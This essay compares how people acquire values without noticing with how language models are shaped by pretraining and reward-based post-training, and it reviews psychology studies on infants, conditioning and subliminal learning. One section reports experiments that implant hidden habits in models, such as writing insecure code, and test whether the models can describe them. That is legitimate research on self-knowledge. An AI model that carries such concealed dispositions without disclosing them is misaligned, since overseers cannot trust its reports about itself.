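# How human implicit value learning differs from gradient-based training of AI models

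## What exactly is being compared?

Implicit value learning is how people come to like, avoid, admire or condemn things without intending to learn or noticing what they have learned. Gradient-based training is how engineers make a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Software adjusts the billions of numbers inside a network in very small steps, first until the network predicts text well, and then until its answers suit the people who judge them. Both processes lead the person or program to favour some courses of action over others.

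Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn against assuming that findings about human learning apply to AI models, or vice versa, because a model can reproduce a pattern in human behaviour through a different process. If a model acts kindly or prefers risky bets, that does not prove it acquired the tendency as a person would. The comparison has to start with the signal each learner receives and what that signal changes.

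### Learning without noticing

The psychologist Arthur Reber coined the term "implicit learning" in 1967, in work on letter strings. Perruchet's review *Implicit Learning* (2008) describes the procedure. Participants study strings that follow a small set of rules about which letter may come after which. In one grammar that several laboratories used, MTTV and VXVRXVT are legal and MXVT is not. The experimenter doesn't mention the rules, and the instructions discourage participants from looking for any. Afterwards, the experimenter reveals that rules exist and asks participants to sort new strings into legal and illegal ones. They do better than chance but cannot say what the rules are. Many later experiments confirmed the result.

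It is less clear what the participants learned. Reber thought they had absorbed the rules. In 1990 Perruchet and Pacteau trained one group on whole strings and another only on the pairs of letters that made up those strings, and the two groups did about equally well. People cannot learn a high-level rule from isolated pairs, so a sense of which pairs are common seems to explain much of the performance. That is simpler than learning the rules, and fairly close to what a language model learns in its first stage of training. It also makes the claim about awareness less certain, because people who cannot state the rules may never have learned them.

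Implicit learning is learning that happens without intention and without awareness of what one has learned. A value here means a lasting disposition to prefer, approve of or pursue something, which shows in choices and judgements. It need not involve feeling or consciousness, so the definition covers both a woman's dislike of cruelty and a model's steady tendency to refuse requests for insults. It excludes passing moods and a cruel line that a model writes because the user asked for a villain. Reber's letter strings are not values, so the claim that people also learn values implicitly needs separate evidence.

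### Training a language model

A language model takes in a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and puts out a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one part of the network influences another. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, the software runs through text that people have written and checks the model's probabilities against the token that actually came next. The measure of error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

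loss = −ln p(right token | the tokens before it)

Shah and colleagues call the same quantity surprisal. The loss is 2.30 when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.1, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and zero when it is 1. Gradient descent then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. The network produces a raw score for each token before converting the scores into probabilities. The upward push on the right token's score is 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, so a worse prediction gets a larger correction: 0.9 when p is 0.1, compared with 0.5 when p is 0.5. The software repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

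That formula measures only how well the model predicted the next word, regardless of whether the sentence is kind or vicious. A pretrained model still learns a great deal about human values, because it has to predict the writing of people who hold them, but it will continue a threat as readily as it continues moral advice.

Post-training narrows this down. It usually begins with demonstrations, in which people or other models write good answers to sample prompts. Developers then train the model on those answers with the same next-token loss.

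Preference judgements come next. Annotators look at two answers to one prompt and pick the better. Asking them about every answer would cost too much, so, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices and supply the rewards in the annotators' place. In the common version, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers under the name Bradley–Terry, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and only the difference between two scores counts:

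P(person prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

The loss is again a negative logarithm, this time of the probability assigned to the choice the person made. If the two answers have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Adding ten points to every answer's score would leave the probabilities and the loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. A low score means that an answer is worse than the alternatives, though it may still be good.

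Finally the model writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and the software makes the better ones likelier. The rule for doing so is the policy gradient:

change in weights ∝ A(y) × ∇ ln π(y | x)

π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and ∇ ln π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability fastest. A(y) is the advantage, the amount by which the answer's reward exceeded the expected reward. A positive advantage moves the weights to make the answer more likely, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and doubling the advantage doubles the change. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method to a 1992 paper by Williams. It also describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular way to get the expected reward by sampling several answers to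 one prompt and comparing them with each other. Most versions add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The reward was the fraction of these five ingredients that a recipe left out. For each dish, the software sampled eight recipes and measured each one's reward against the group's average and spread. When all eight rewards were the same, there was nothing to compare, so the software skipped the group. This happened in 38 to 50 per cent of steps.

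### A blow and a cruel reply

Suppose a four-year-old hits her little brother and he bursts into tears. She hears him cry and sees his face, probably hears a parent's sharp voice, and may feel something herself. None of this reaches her as a number, and nothing marks which of her recent movements was at fault, though here she can easily connect the tears with the blow. Within moments, the experience starts to alter connections in the same brain that controlled the blow. If the tears surprised her, she may learn partly from the difference between what she expected and what happened. Later she can report that she hit him and he cried, but not how much the event changed her. Its effect on her values may be implicit even though her memory of it is explicit. If she hits less at five than at four, she may offer a reason, but she can't check how much that afternoon contributed.

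Suppose a model in post-training is given a prompt from a student who has failed an exam, and four replies are sampled, one of which mocks the student. If the reward model scores the mocking reply 1 and the others 4, 5 and 6, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.87. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.6, 0, 0.5 and 1.1. The update makes the mocking reply less likely, gives the reply that scored 4 no push either way, and makes the other two more likely.

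Those four numbers are the entire training signal. Nobody cried, and the student was quite possibly just a line in a file of prompts. The −1.6 applies equally to every word of the mocking reply, including harmless ones like "the" and "you". It takes many samples for the insult to stand out as what low-scoring replies have in common. If all four replies had been equally cruel and scored 1 each, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the scores. The girl, by contrast, would have seen her brother cry no matter how her action compared with the alternatives.

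The timing also differs, because the training software changes the model after it has finished writing, usually in one batch with many unrelated prompts. No record of the replies or their scores goes into the model's later input, so if it ever mocked a failing student during training, the finished model has no memory of it.

*NeuroAI and Beyond*, a workshop report by Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), describes biological learning as running on many time scales, from seconds for getting used to a sound or smell to millennia for evolution. It describes language models as having only two, a long pretraining and then use, during which the weights stay fixed. This is a fair but slightly simplified description of the standard case. It leaves out post-training, and *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) surveys methods by which models keep adapting after deployment.

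### Is pretraining more like evolution or like childhood?

Evolution, which works on genes across generations, gave the girl an aversion to pain and a brain ready to learn. What happens to her after birth changes her brain but not her DNA sequence. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains how separate evolution is from learning within a lifetime. When an animal dies, what it learned is lost and only its genome is passed on, though humans also pass on some of their learning as culture. Pope estimates that even at a cautious two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution takes one step.

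Artificial networks normally lack this two-part structure. In *Model Connectomes*, Kotar and Tuckute (2025) call evolution the outer loop and individual learning the inner loop, and note that a standard network inherits nothing and is trained in one large run. In a preliminary experiment, they gave a language model an inherited wiring pattern before training it on 100 million tokens, and the model matched or beat two comparable models.

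Researchers disagree about which loop pretraining resembles. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, called it "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. His example was a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes and can hardly have learned to do so. Pretraining is the engineer's practical substitute for such inborn abilities. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) had suggested that training a network from scratch may be more like simulating evolution than like an adult learning a concept. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) likens DNA to a pretrained model.

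The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that DNA cannot store the strength of every synapse. He argued that evolution gives an animal a way to find knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed but answered that pretraining does both, since it also builds circuits that let the model pick up new patterns from its prompt.

The opposing camp compares pretraining with growing up. Pope is a leading researcher in shard theory, which the podcast AXRP (2023) introduces as a view of AI alignment that emphasizes similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats a single training run as development. In its account, evolution happens only across models, as developers copy and retrain the successful ones.

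This second camp has the better case on mechanism, because gradient descent corrects connection strengths inside one learner, example by example, and natural selection does not. Karpathy has a point about the role of pretraining, which ends before the model's first conversation and is the base for everything later. But neither analogy quite captures what matters for values. Evolution gave the girl some standard by which certain things are bad before she had learned anything. Pretraining gives a model countless descriptions of people who have such standards, and the model gets a standard for its own conduct later, from the demonstrations and the reward model. In a brain, the two kinds of learning may well happen at the same time, as *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) suggests.

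### Can a model's learning be "implicit"?

Reber's term "implicit learning" covers both learning without meaning to and being unaware of the acquired knowledge when tested. Perruchet's review discusses the two separately.

The first holds almost by construction for weight updates, because software changes the model from outside and no notice of the change appears in the model's input. But "implicit" then doesn't distinguish one weight update from another, since all are equally unannounced, even when the training text is an explicit list of rules. In people, the word distinguishes implicit learning from deliberate study, since the same person could have sat down and studied the grammar. The closest a model comes to deliberate study is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from the current input and leaves the weights alone. Confusingly, *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025)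 applies Reber's term to in-context learning.

The other half, what the model can report afterwards, can be tested by experiment, and the results are mixed. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained one model to choose risky bets and another to write insecure code. Neither saw any training example that described the habit. When asked about themselves, the models gave answers that matched their habits 100 and 85 per cent of the time, respectively. These answers may not show self-knowledge, because many of the questions named the options ("risk or safety?") and called for a one-word answer. The researchers could also produce nearly the whole effect by adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activity. Perhaps that vector just makes the model favour risk, both in its bets and in its choice of words. The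 researchers suggest that the models may be adopting a persona for each domain.

Agarwal's recipe model looks more like Reber's participants. Training raised the share of its dishes free of all five ingredients from 4 to about 90 per cent. When Agarwal asked it to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid, its lists included an average of 0.07 of the five after reward training, down from 0.48 before any training. Yet when Agarwal asked which ingredients it would personally use, its answers predicted its later recipes with 87.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.4 per cent for guesses based on each ingredient's usual rate. The reward penalised the ingredients' names, and the model also largely stopped mentioning them when describing what a chef would use. It would therefore have trouble reporting that it avoids those ingredients, because it has learned not to write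 their names.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tested a wider range of implanted habits. Without help, models of up to 14 billion parameters (weights) described the habit less than 10 per cent of the time, and larger models did no better than small ones. An add-on that the researchers had trained on other models with known habits raised the figure to 77.3 per cent for the largest model. So the information is in the weights, but ordinary training does not teach the model to put it into words. *Looking Inward* (2024) provides similar evidence, since models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. "Implicit" is therefore a reasonable label for much of what training instils, provided it means only that the model has a tendency that it does not describe unprompted, and does not suggest a conscious mind from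 which something is hidden.

Five differences between the girl and the model could affect which values form and how long they last. She has bodily needs, which a model lacks, and may have hit her brother because she was tired or hungry. She has a body and lives among other people, while the model mostly has text about bodies and people. Her brother's tears make her feel something, whereas a reward score is a number used in a calculation. Her four years of experience contain far less data than a training corpus, but all of it is first-hand. She will also keep learning with the same brain from whatever follows the quarrel, whereas conversations don't change the weights of most models in use today.

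## How good is the evidence that people learn values without awareness?

Moral rules differ so much from place to place that a newborn can't know which ones apply at home, so people clearly learn many of their values. *Moral Learning* (Nichols, 2026) gives the example of marriage between first cousins. Parts of Korea forbid it and Saudi Arabia permits it. In parts of south India, a man may marry his mother's brother's daughter but not his mother's sister's daughter.

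People may learn many of their values explicitly. Adults tell children the rules, and Nichols treats the ability to learn from what other people say as a critical part of moral learning. The evidence that people also pick up values without noticing is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Some of the best-known findings shrank or disappeared when researchers ran larger studies or checked awareness more strictly. An effect that does not exist in people can't carry over to language models, so it makes sense to check which effects are real before comparing the two.

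### Syllables at eight months

Babies are useful evidence because an eight-month-old cannot set out to study anything. In *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1996), Saffran, Aslin and Newport played babies two minutes of a synthetic voice that ran four made-up words together without pauses or stress. One set was pabiku, tibudo, golatu and daropi. The only cue to where a word ended was how often one syllable followed another. Within golatu, "la" always followed "go". Any of the other three words could follow golatu, so "da" followed "tu" only a third of the time.

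The researchers then played words and part-words one at a time and measured how long each baby listened. A part-word such as tudaro joins the end of golatu to the start of daropi. The 24 babies listened for an average of 6.77 seconds to words and 7.60 seconds to part-words, presumably because the words had become familiar and less interesting. The babies had also heard tudaro less often than golatu, so they might have been tracking only how common each string was. The same researchers ruled out that explanation in 1998 by making the two kinds of string equally frequent.

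This is good evidence that babies can learn without intending to. It doesn't show whether they are aware of what they learn, because babies can't report what they notice. Like Reber's letter strings, the syllables also have nothing to do with values.

### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported that babies too young to talk preferred a character who helped to one who hindered, which is much closer to a value. Hamlin's later article *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* describes the play that the babies watched. The climber, a wooden disc with googly eyes, easily gets up a gentle slope and then fails twice on a steeper one. On the third try, either a helper bumps it to the top from below or a hinderer pushes it back down. After watching both endings several times, the baby can reach for one of the two characters. In the 2007 study, all 12 six-month-olds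 and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

Scarf and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012), that the babies might have just liked whichever character appeared with something fun, without judging anyone. The climber had bounced when it reached the top, so the babies always saw the helper together with a cheerful event. When the researchers moved the bounce, the babies' choices changed to match. Hamlin replied that the direction of the climber's gaze matters, because babies need to see where it is trying to go.

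In the largest test, 37 laboratories on five continents studied 1,018 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*). Of those who saw the climber, 49.34 per cent chose the helper. In a comparison group that saw an inanimate object pushed in the same way, 55.85 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. With around 300 babies in the helper condition, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so these data are hard to reconcile with even a moderate preference of 60 per cent in this version of the play.

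The laboratories showed films, whereas the babies in 2007 had watched real objects. This may explain part of the difference in results, but it can't explain all of it. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis of 181 results from 4,036 infants and toddlers, found that live shows and films gave different results. But some studies with live puppets have failed, and some with recorded puppets have succeeded. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice tried to repeat a live show in which 75 per cent of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper, and later researchers count both attempts as failures. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed recorded puppets to 24 babies over video calls. One rabbit always returned a bear's lost ball and another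 always ran off with it. Afterwards, 22 of the 24 babies looked longer at the helpful rabbit, for an average of 10.06 seconds against 6.58.

In *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), a blog post about the 37-laboratory project, the developmental psychologist Michael Frank raises the possibility that this particular film was a poor one. The action may have been too fast, for example, and showing the same film to a thousand babies still tests only one film. Frank thinks the original result may have been a false positive, or the preference may be real and researchers may not know how to bring it out reliably. The second explanation would still be a concern, because leading experts on the effect helped design the film. It is also consistent with *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020), in which 16 of 32 babies chose the helper even though Hamlin had given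 the researchers detailed advice on how to run the procedure.

The 37 laboratories first reported that babies who watched until they lost interest, and so had presumably taken in the story, were more likely to choose the helper or the upward pusher. A published correction (2025) limits this result to the babies who saw the inanimate object, so it no longer supports a preference for helpers.

Across all the studies in the meta-analysis, 64 per cent of infants preferred the kinder character. The meta-analysis found no sign that researchers had held back disappointing results, but studies with larger samples found smaller effects, which makes repeated successes in small samples less persuasive than their number suggests. The measure is also a problem, because longer attention meant that babies found something unfamiliar in the syllable experiment, whereas Woo and colleagues read it as liking.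 In their later experiments, a small inconsistency was enough to disturb the preference. When one rabbit broke its pattern once after four consistent acts, only one of the planned analyses still found that babies favoured the more helpful rabbit, and none did when the odd act came first.

Even a solid preference for helpers would be weak evidence of learning. Woo and colleagues think natural selection may have supplied the basic ability to form such impressions, with experience only adjusting it. The sceptical explanation, by contrast, does involve learning a value, because a baby who likes a character for appearing alongside a cheerful bounce has acquired that liking within minutes.

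### What can a person fail to notice?

Adults can report what they saw and remember, which allows more precise tests. But "without awareness" can mean several things. Suppose a shopper comes to prefer a brand of soda after seeing it next to pictures of happy families. She may be unaware of the stimulus if the can appeared for only a fiftieth of a second. She may be unaware of the pairing if she saw the cans and the families but didn't notice that they went together. Or she may be unaware of the influence if she remembers the advertisements but insists that she just likes the taste.

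When people talk about unconscious values, they usually mean that someone is unaware of how an experience influenced what they value. A woman who dislikes dogs, for example, may remember being bitten without connecting the bite to her dislike. Most of the experiments below test awareness of the stimulus or the pairing, which are easier to control. A finding that people don't learn from pictures they cannot see would not rule out cases like hers.

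### Liking what is familiar

People tend to like a neutral thing more after encountering it repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Older experiments suggested that the effect is even stronger when people don't notice the thing. Bornstein and D'Agostino showed people pictures for either 5 or 500 milliseconds. Liking increased with repetition for both sets, but it increased more for the 5-millisecond pictures, which people could not recognise later. But in a similar experiment with 40 and 400 milliseconds, Newell and Shanks found that liking rose only for the pictures people had seen longest and most often, which were also the ones they recognised best.

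de Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013), in *Exposure Is Not Enough*, point out a flaw in this method. A picture shown for longer is easier to notice, but the brain also has more time to process it, so nobody can tell which of the two matters. They fixed this by showing every picture for a full second. Students wore glasses with one red and one green lens, so that each eye received a different image. When one eye got an abstract outline and the other got rapidly flashing patterns, the students usually saw only the patterns. To make an outline visible, the researchers showed it to both eyes. After each exposure, the students reported whether they had seen an outline, and the researchers discarded any supposedly hidden outline that a student had noticed even once.

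Liking rose slightly with repetition among the 842 students with complete data on visible outlines (d = 0.17, where d measures effect size in standard deviations) but hardly changed among the 597 with complete data on hidden outlines (d = 0.02). The difference between the two effects was unreliable, and the researchers drew no strong conclusion from this experiment. They then repeated it with faces, which usually produce a larger effect, and liking again rose only for those that the students had seen.

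The effect is well established for visible things, even if it was small here. The claim that it also occurs without awareness rests on older studies that mostly tested recognition afterwards. A person who sees something and then forgets it can fail a recognition test twenty minutes later and be wrongly counted as unaware.

### Liking by association

If a new brand of soda keeps appearing next to pleasant pictures, people usually come to like it more. This is evaluative conditioning, a change in how much someone likes a thing after it has been paired with something pleasant or unpleasant. The standard estimate comes from Hofmann and colleagues' *Evaluative Conditioning in Humans* (2010), which combined 214 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.52, or about half a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, a rating of something paired with pleasant things will be higher than a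 rating of something paired with unpleasant things roughly 64 per cent of the time. The effect was larger in people who were aware of the pairing.

Two families of theory differ on whether awareness is necessary. According to propositional theories, people come to like the soda because they form a conscious belief about it, such as "this one came with the nice pictures". Dual-process theories include this route and add a second, in which a link between the soda and pleasantness forms automatically. Both predict that people will ordinarily come to like the soda. But if a person is unaware that the soda and the pictures went together, propositional theories predict no change in liking, whereas dual-process theories allow for one.

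The argument depends on how researchers decide that someone was unaware. They usually ask people afterwards, which can produce errors in both directions. If participants noticed a pairing and then forgot it, researchers will label them unaware and attribute their new liking to unconscious learning, which favours dual-process theories. But participants may also have no memory of the pairing and infer it from their feelings: the soda seems nice, so it was probably next to something nice. Their answers will then be right more often than chance, and researchers will label them aware and miss real unconscious learning, which favours propositional theories. The published results are correspondingly mixed. Olson and Fazio found conditioning in people who seemed unaware of the pairings, while Pleyers and colleagues found it only for pairs that people could recall.

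*A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects* (Stahl, Bena and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a better measure of awareness should ask about each item rather than sort people into aware and unaware. It should ask whether the picture shown with the item was pleasant or unpleasant, because someone may forget the exact picture but remember that it was pleasant. It should ask this at the moment of judgement, because the memory may be gone by a later test. The paper's own task gave participants two pairs of buttons, each pair marked "pleasant" and "unpleasant". If participants felt they remembered what an item had appeared with, they used one pair to report that memory; otherwise, they used the other pair to say how they felt about the item.

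The results gave no support to the idea that conditioning can occur without a feeling of remembering the pairing. This weakens dual-process theories but does not refute them. The same experiments suggest that people's likings can influence even confident memories, so a person who claims to remember a pairing may partly be reporting how they feel about the item. Stahl and colleagues also note that a test at the moment of judgement measures what people feel they remember, not what they noticed while learning.

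A more direct approach is to stop people from noticing the pairings. Heycke, Aust and Stahl (2017), in *Subliminal influence on preferences?*, showed participants drawings of cars while playing pleasant or unpleasant sounds. Using sounds let participants take in both parts of a pair at once, which an automatic process may require. In the first experiment, each car appeared ten times, for either 1,000 or 17 milliseconds, between two masking patterns. After every trial, participants picked the car from a set of eight. They were right 88 per cent of the time for the long displays and 21 per cent for the short ones, compared with 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. If they either saw the car or guessed at random, they saw it in about one short display in ten.

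The researchers deliberately did not make the cars completely invisible, because a failure to learn from invisible cars might only mean that nothing had reached the brain. In the first two experiments, people came to prefer the cars with pleasant sounds when the display was long but not when it was short. An earlier series of six experiments from the same laboratory had also found no effect with brief displays. But a third, preregistered experiment found some indication of an effect at 20 milliseconds. That experiment left out the identification task after each trial, which may have interfered with automatic learning in the first two. Alternatively, participants may have consciously seen a few of the cars, as they had before, and those few may have produced the effect. Stahl and colleagues conclude that, in general, experiments that prevent people from taking in the pairings have not supported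 unconscious conditioning.

### Rewards for symbols nobody saw

The most striking positive result comes from research on learning from rewards. In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) flashed unfamiliar symbols at 20 people for 33 or 50 milliseconds between masking images. On each trial, participants chose between a safe option that paid nothing and a risky one. The risky option won a pound after some symbols, lost a pound after others, and neither won nor lost money after the rest. Since nobody could see the symbols, the experimenters encouraged participants to follow their intuition.

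Participants learned to some extent. By the end, they made the right choice about 63 per cent of the time, and they won £7.50 on average, where guessing would have earned nothing. When the experimenters uncovered the symbols, participants said they had never seen any of them, but they liked the winning ones better than the losing ones. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to reward, followed the values that a simple learning program would have assigned to the hidden symbols.

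The evidence depends on whether the symbols were really invisible, and the experimenters checked this more carefully than most. They tested whether participants could tell two masked symbols apart, instead of relying on memory. The group got 48 per cent right, no better than guessing. The test was fairly weak for any one person, because someone can score 58 per cent on 120 trials without differing significantly from chance. People who scored higher did tend to win a little more money (a correlation of 0.26), but with only 20 participants a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. The experimenters also excluded two people who could describe parts of the symbols. Both had won unusually large amounts, which suggests that even slight awareness can greatly improve performance on this task.

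Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, used a very similar task but checked awareness on every trial, which caught moments of awareness that a single test at the end would have missed. Participants said whether the hidden symbol was symmetrical and whether they had any confidence in that answer or were guessing. A trial counted as aware if the answer was right and they had any confidence in it. This happened on about 17 per cent of trials, even though the researchers had adjusted the display time to each person's threshold.

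The researchers also recorded heartbeats. The heart normally slows more after bad feedback than after good, which seems to be part of how the body registers a mistake. This happened on the aware trials, but on the unaware trials the heart responded the same way to wins and losses, which suggests that participants had not learned what the hidden symbols were worth. Skora and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which learning also failed when awareness was strictly controlled, and one by Mastropasqua and Turatto in which it succeeded.

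This doesn't prove that the 2008 result was a mistake. Only 27 people remained in the analysis of unaware trials, and answering questions about a symbol after every choice might disturb the intuition that the task depends on. Still, the stricter the check for awareness, the less learning there seems to be, as one would expect if the learning came from a few conscious glimpses of the symbols.

### Do such changes last?

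A liking counts as a value here only if it lasts. Pine, Mendelsohn and Dudai (2014), in *Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates*, say that unconscious likings do last. They flashed Japanese characters for 50 milliseconds, some signalling a small win and others a small loss. The 40 participants chose correctly 51.4 per cent of the time during learning, just above chance. On the second day, the experimenters made every character equally likely to signal a win or a loss. On the third day, they showed the characters openly and asked people which they preferred. A control group of 21 chose the former winners about twice as often as the former losers, although they recognised the old characters no better than new ones.

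It is strange that such weak learning left such a strong preference. By the third day, the same people had lost any tendency to bet correctly on the hidden characters. The other 19 participants had a short reminder before the second day's session and showed no preference afterwards. Pine and colleagues take this as evidence that recalling a memory makes it open to change. They may be right, but the lasting preference still appeared in only one of two small groups. The main comparison also treats 84 choices as independent, although 21 people made four each. A test that accounted for this was only just significant. The result is interesting but needs to be repeated in a much larger study.

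A far larger study of durability suggests the opposite, though it concerns a different sort of change. *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences: II* (Lai and colleagues, 2016) tested nine ways to weaken an automatic preference for white over Black people. It measured the preference with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort faces and words as fast as they can. The test scores people as preferring white people if they sort faster when white faces, rather than Black faces, share a key with pleasant words. In one intervention, participants read a vivid story in which a white man attacks them and a Black man rescues them. Others used evaluative conditioning, or had people rehearse a plan to think "good" when they saw a Black face.

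All nine interventions immediately reduced implicit racial preference, but none still had an effect several hours to several days later. The study had 6,321 participants, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The interventions also didn't change the racial preferences people reported.

Participants consciously saw the faces and read the story, so the study is about how stable automatic preferences are after a short, open attempt to change them. The change may have faded because people had built up the original preference over many years, and ten minutes of contrary experience was too little to replace it. Or the test may partly measure whatever is on someone's mind, such as a heroic rescuer they read about five minutes earlier. These explanations imply different things about how deep the original preference goes, and we can't tell from the fading alone which is right. Under either explanation,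 a change on an immediate test isn't enough to show that someone has a new value.

Preferences formed through ordinary evaluative conditioning seem more durable. In several experiments that Pine and colleagues cite, preferences for visible things persisted even after people had seen those things many times without the pleasant or unpleasant items once paired with them. Hofmann and colleagues did find smaller effects after such a phase, so the preferences can weaken. People who remember the original pairing may also just be answering from memory.

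### Which findings are firm enough to use?

The best supported of these claims is that people learn without intending to. Babies pick up statistical patterns in syllables without trying, and adults do much the same with letter strings. Woo and colleagues review research that found adults also form impressions of other people's characters without trying to, and that bad behaviour weighs more heavily in those impressions than good. People can learn unintentionally in these ways and still notice what they are learning at the time.

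The evidence for evaluative conditioning with visible stimuli is also firm. This is probably the most useful finding for a comparison with language models, because it involves liking and the size of the effect is reasonably well known. Mere exposure to visible stimuli is a sound but weaker second choice. Both findings support the modest claim that people come to like things through repetition and association, without having decided to. Tests of what people saw or remembered do not settle whether they know that this is why they like them.

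Subliminal experiments do not provide firm enough evidence that people learn values without awareness. They also cannot rule out a slow effect that builds up over years. A laboratory session offers perhaps ten pairings of a car and a noise, while a child hears the same tone of voice about the same neighbours for fifteen years. But no one has demonstrated such a slow effect with a good measure of awareness, and it would be odd to expect models to reproduce an effect that researchers cannot reliably produce in people.

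A larger study is needed before accepting the claim that unconscious likings persist for days. The preference for helpers may turn out to be real, but for now it should not be used as a benchmark for anything else.

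## What difference does it make that models have no bodily needs?

In the conditioning experiments, pleasant pictures stayed pleasant throughout, but the value of many things people like changes as they get more of them. Bread is very valuable to someone who hasn't eaten since yesterday, of little value to someone who has just eaten two sandwiches, and unpleasant to someone who has eaten six. So what a creature with a body learns from getting something depends partly on how much of it the creature already has. The standard training of a language model has no equivalent of this effect.

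### Reward as relief

Reinforcement learning, the theory of learning from rewards, usually takes the reward as given. As Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whoever builds the model decides what counts as a reward. The theory can then explain how a rat learns to get food pellets, but not why pellets are rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed an answer. For each quantity that the body regulates, such as water, glucose or temperature, there is a set point, the level the body needs. Drive is the distance between the body's current state and the set point, and reward is the amount by which drive falls:

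reward = drive before − drive after

The distance can be measured in several ways, and the square of the deficit is easy to work with. Suppose someone is 4 units short of food and eats three meals of 2 units each.

| Meal | Food level, relative to set point | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −4 to −2 | 16 to 4 | +12 |
| Second | −2 to 0 | 4 to 0 | +4 |
| Third | 0 to +2 | 0 to 4 | −4 |

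The three meals are identical, but the first is three times as rewarding as the second because it relieves a more serious shortage, and the third is punishing because it takes the body past its set point.

The same arithmetic makes a hungry animal cautious. At a deficit of 4, a guaranteed meal of 2 units is worth 12. A coin flip between 4 units and nothing also supplies 2 units on average, but it is worth only 8, half of the 16 that 4 units would bring.

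Needs can also compete. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula for drive is

D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where h is the current level of one bodily quantity, h* is its set point, and the sum runs over all the needs. The table uses n = 2 and m = 1. If n is larger than m and both are above 1, a strong need lowers the value of satisfying any other. With n = 3 and m = 2, for example, a drink of 2 units is worth 5.2 to an animal that is 4 units short of water, but only 1.8 if the animal is also 6 units short of food. This fits the observation that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

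### Need changes what an animal learns

A passing appetite doesn't last long enough to count as a value in the sense used here, but bodily need also affects learning that does last. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) reviews experiments in which salt is rewarding to animals that lack it and unpleasant to animals that have enough. In one, by Cone and colleagues, animals received salt after a cue while the researchers recorded from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that seems to signal the difference between expected and actual reward. When the animals lacked salt in both training and testing, the neurons responded to the cue, as they normally do once an animal has learned what a cue predicts. When the animals had enough salt in training and lacked it only in testing, the neurons responded to the salt itself, as though the animals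 had learned nothing about the cue. Each group had only about five animals, but the pattern is hard to explain if a reward has the same value regardless of the body's state.

van Swieten and Bogacz's own model makes the effect of need on learning very large. After each reward, the animal's expectation changes in proportion to

m² (r − V)

where m is the size of the need, r is the amount received and V is the amount expected. An animal with ten times the need would therefore start learning a hundred times as fast. What it learns can outlast the need, since some animals still prefer an option that they learned about while hungry after they have eaten their fill.

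Bodies can also learn to respond before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received the same cue each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the researchers presented the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned to warm up at the cue, presumably without intending to.

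### The body's reward is also an estimate

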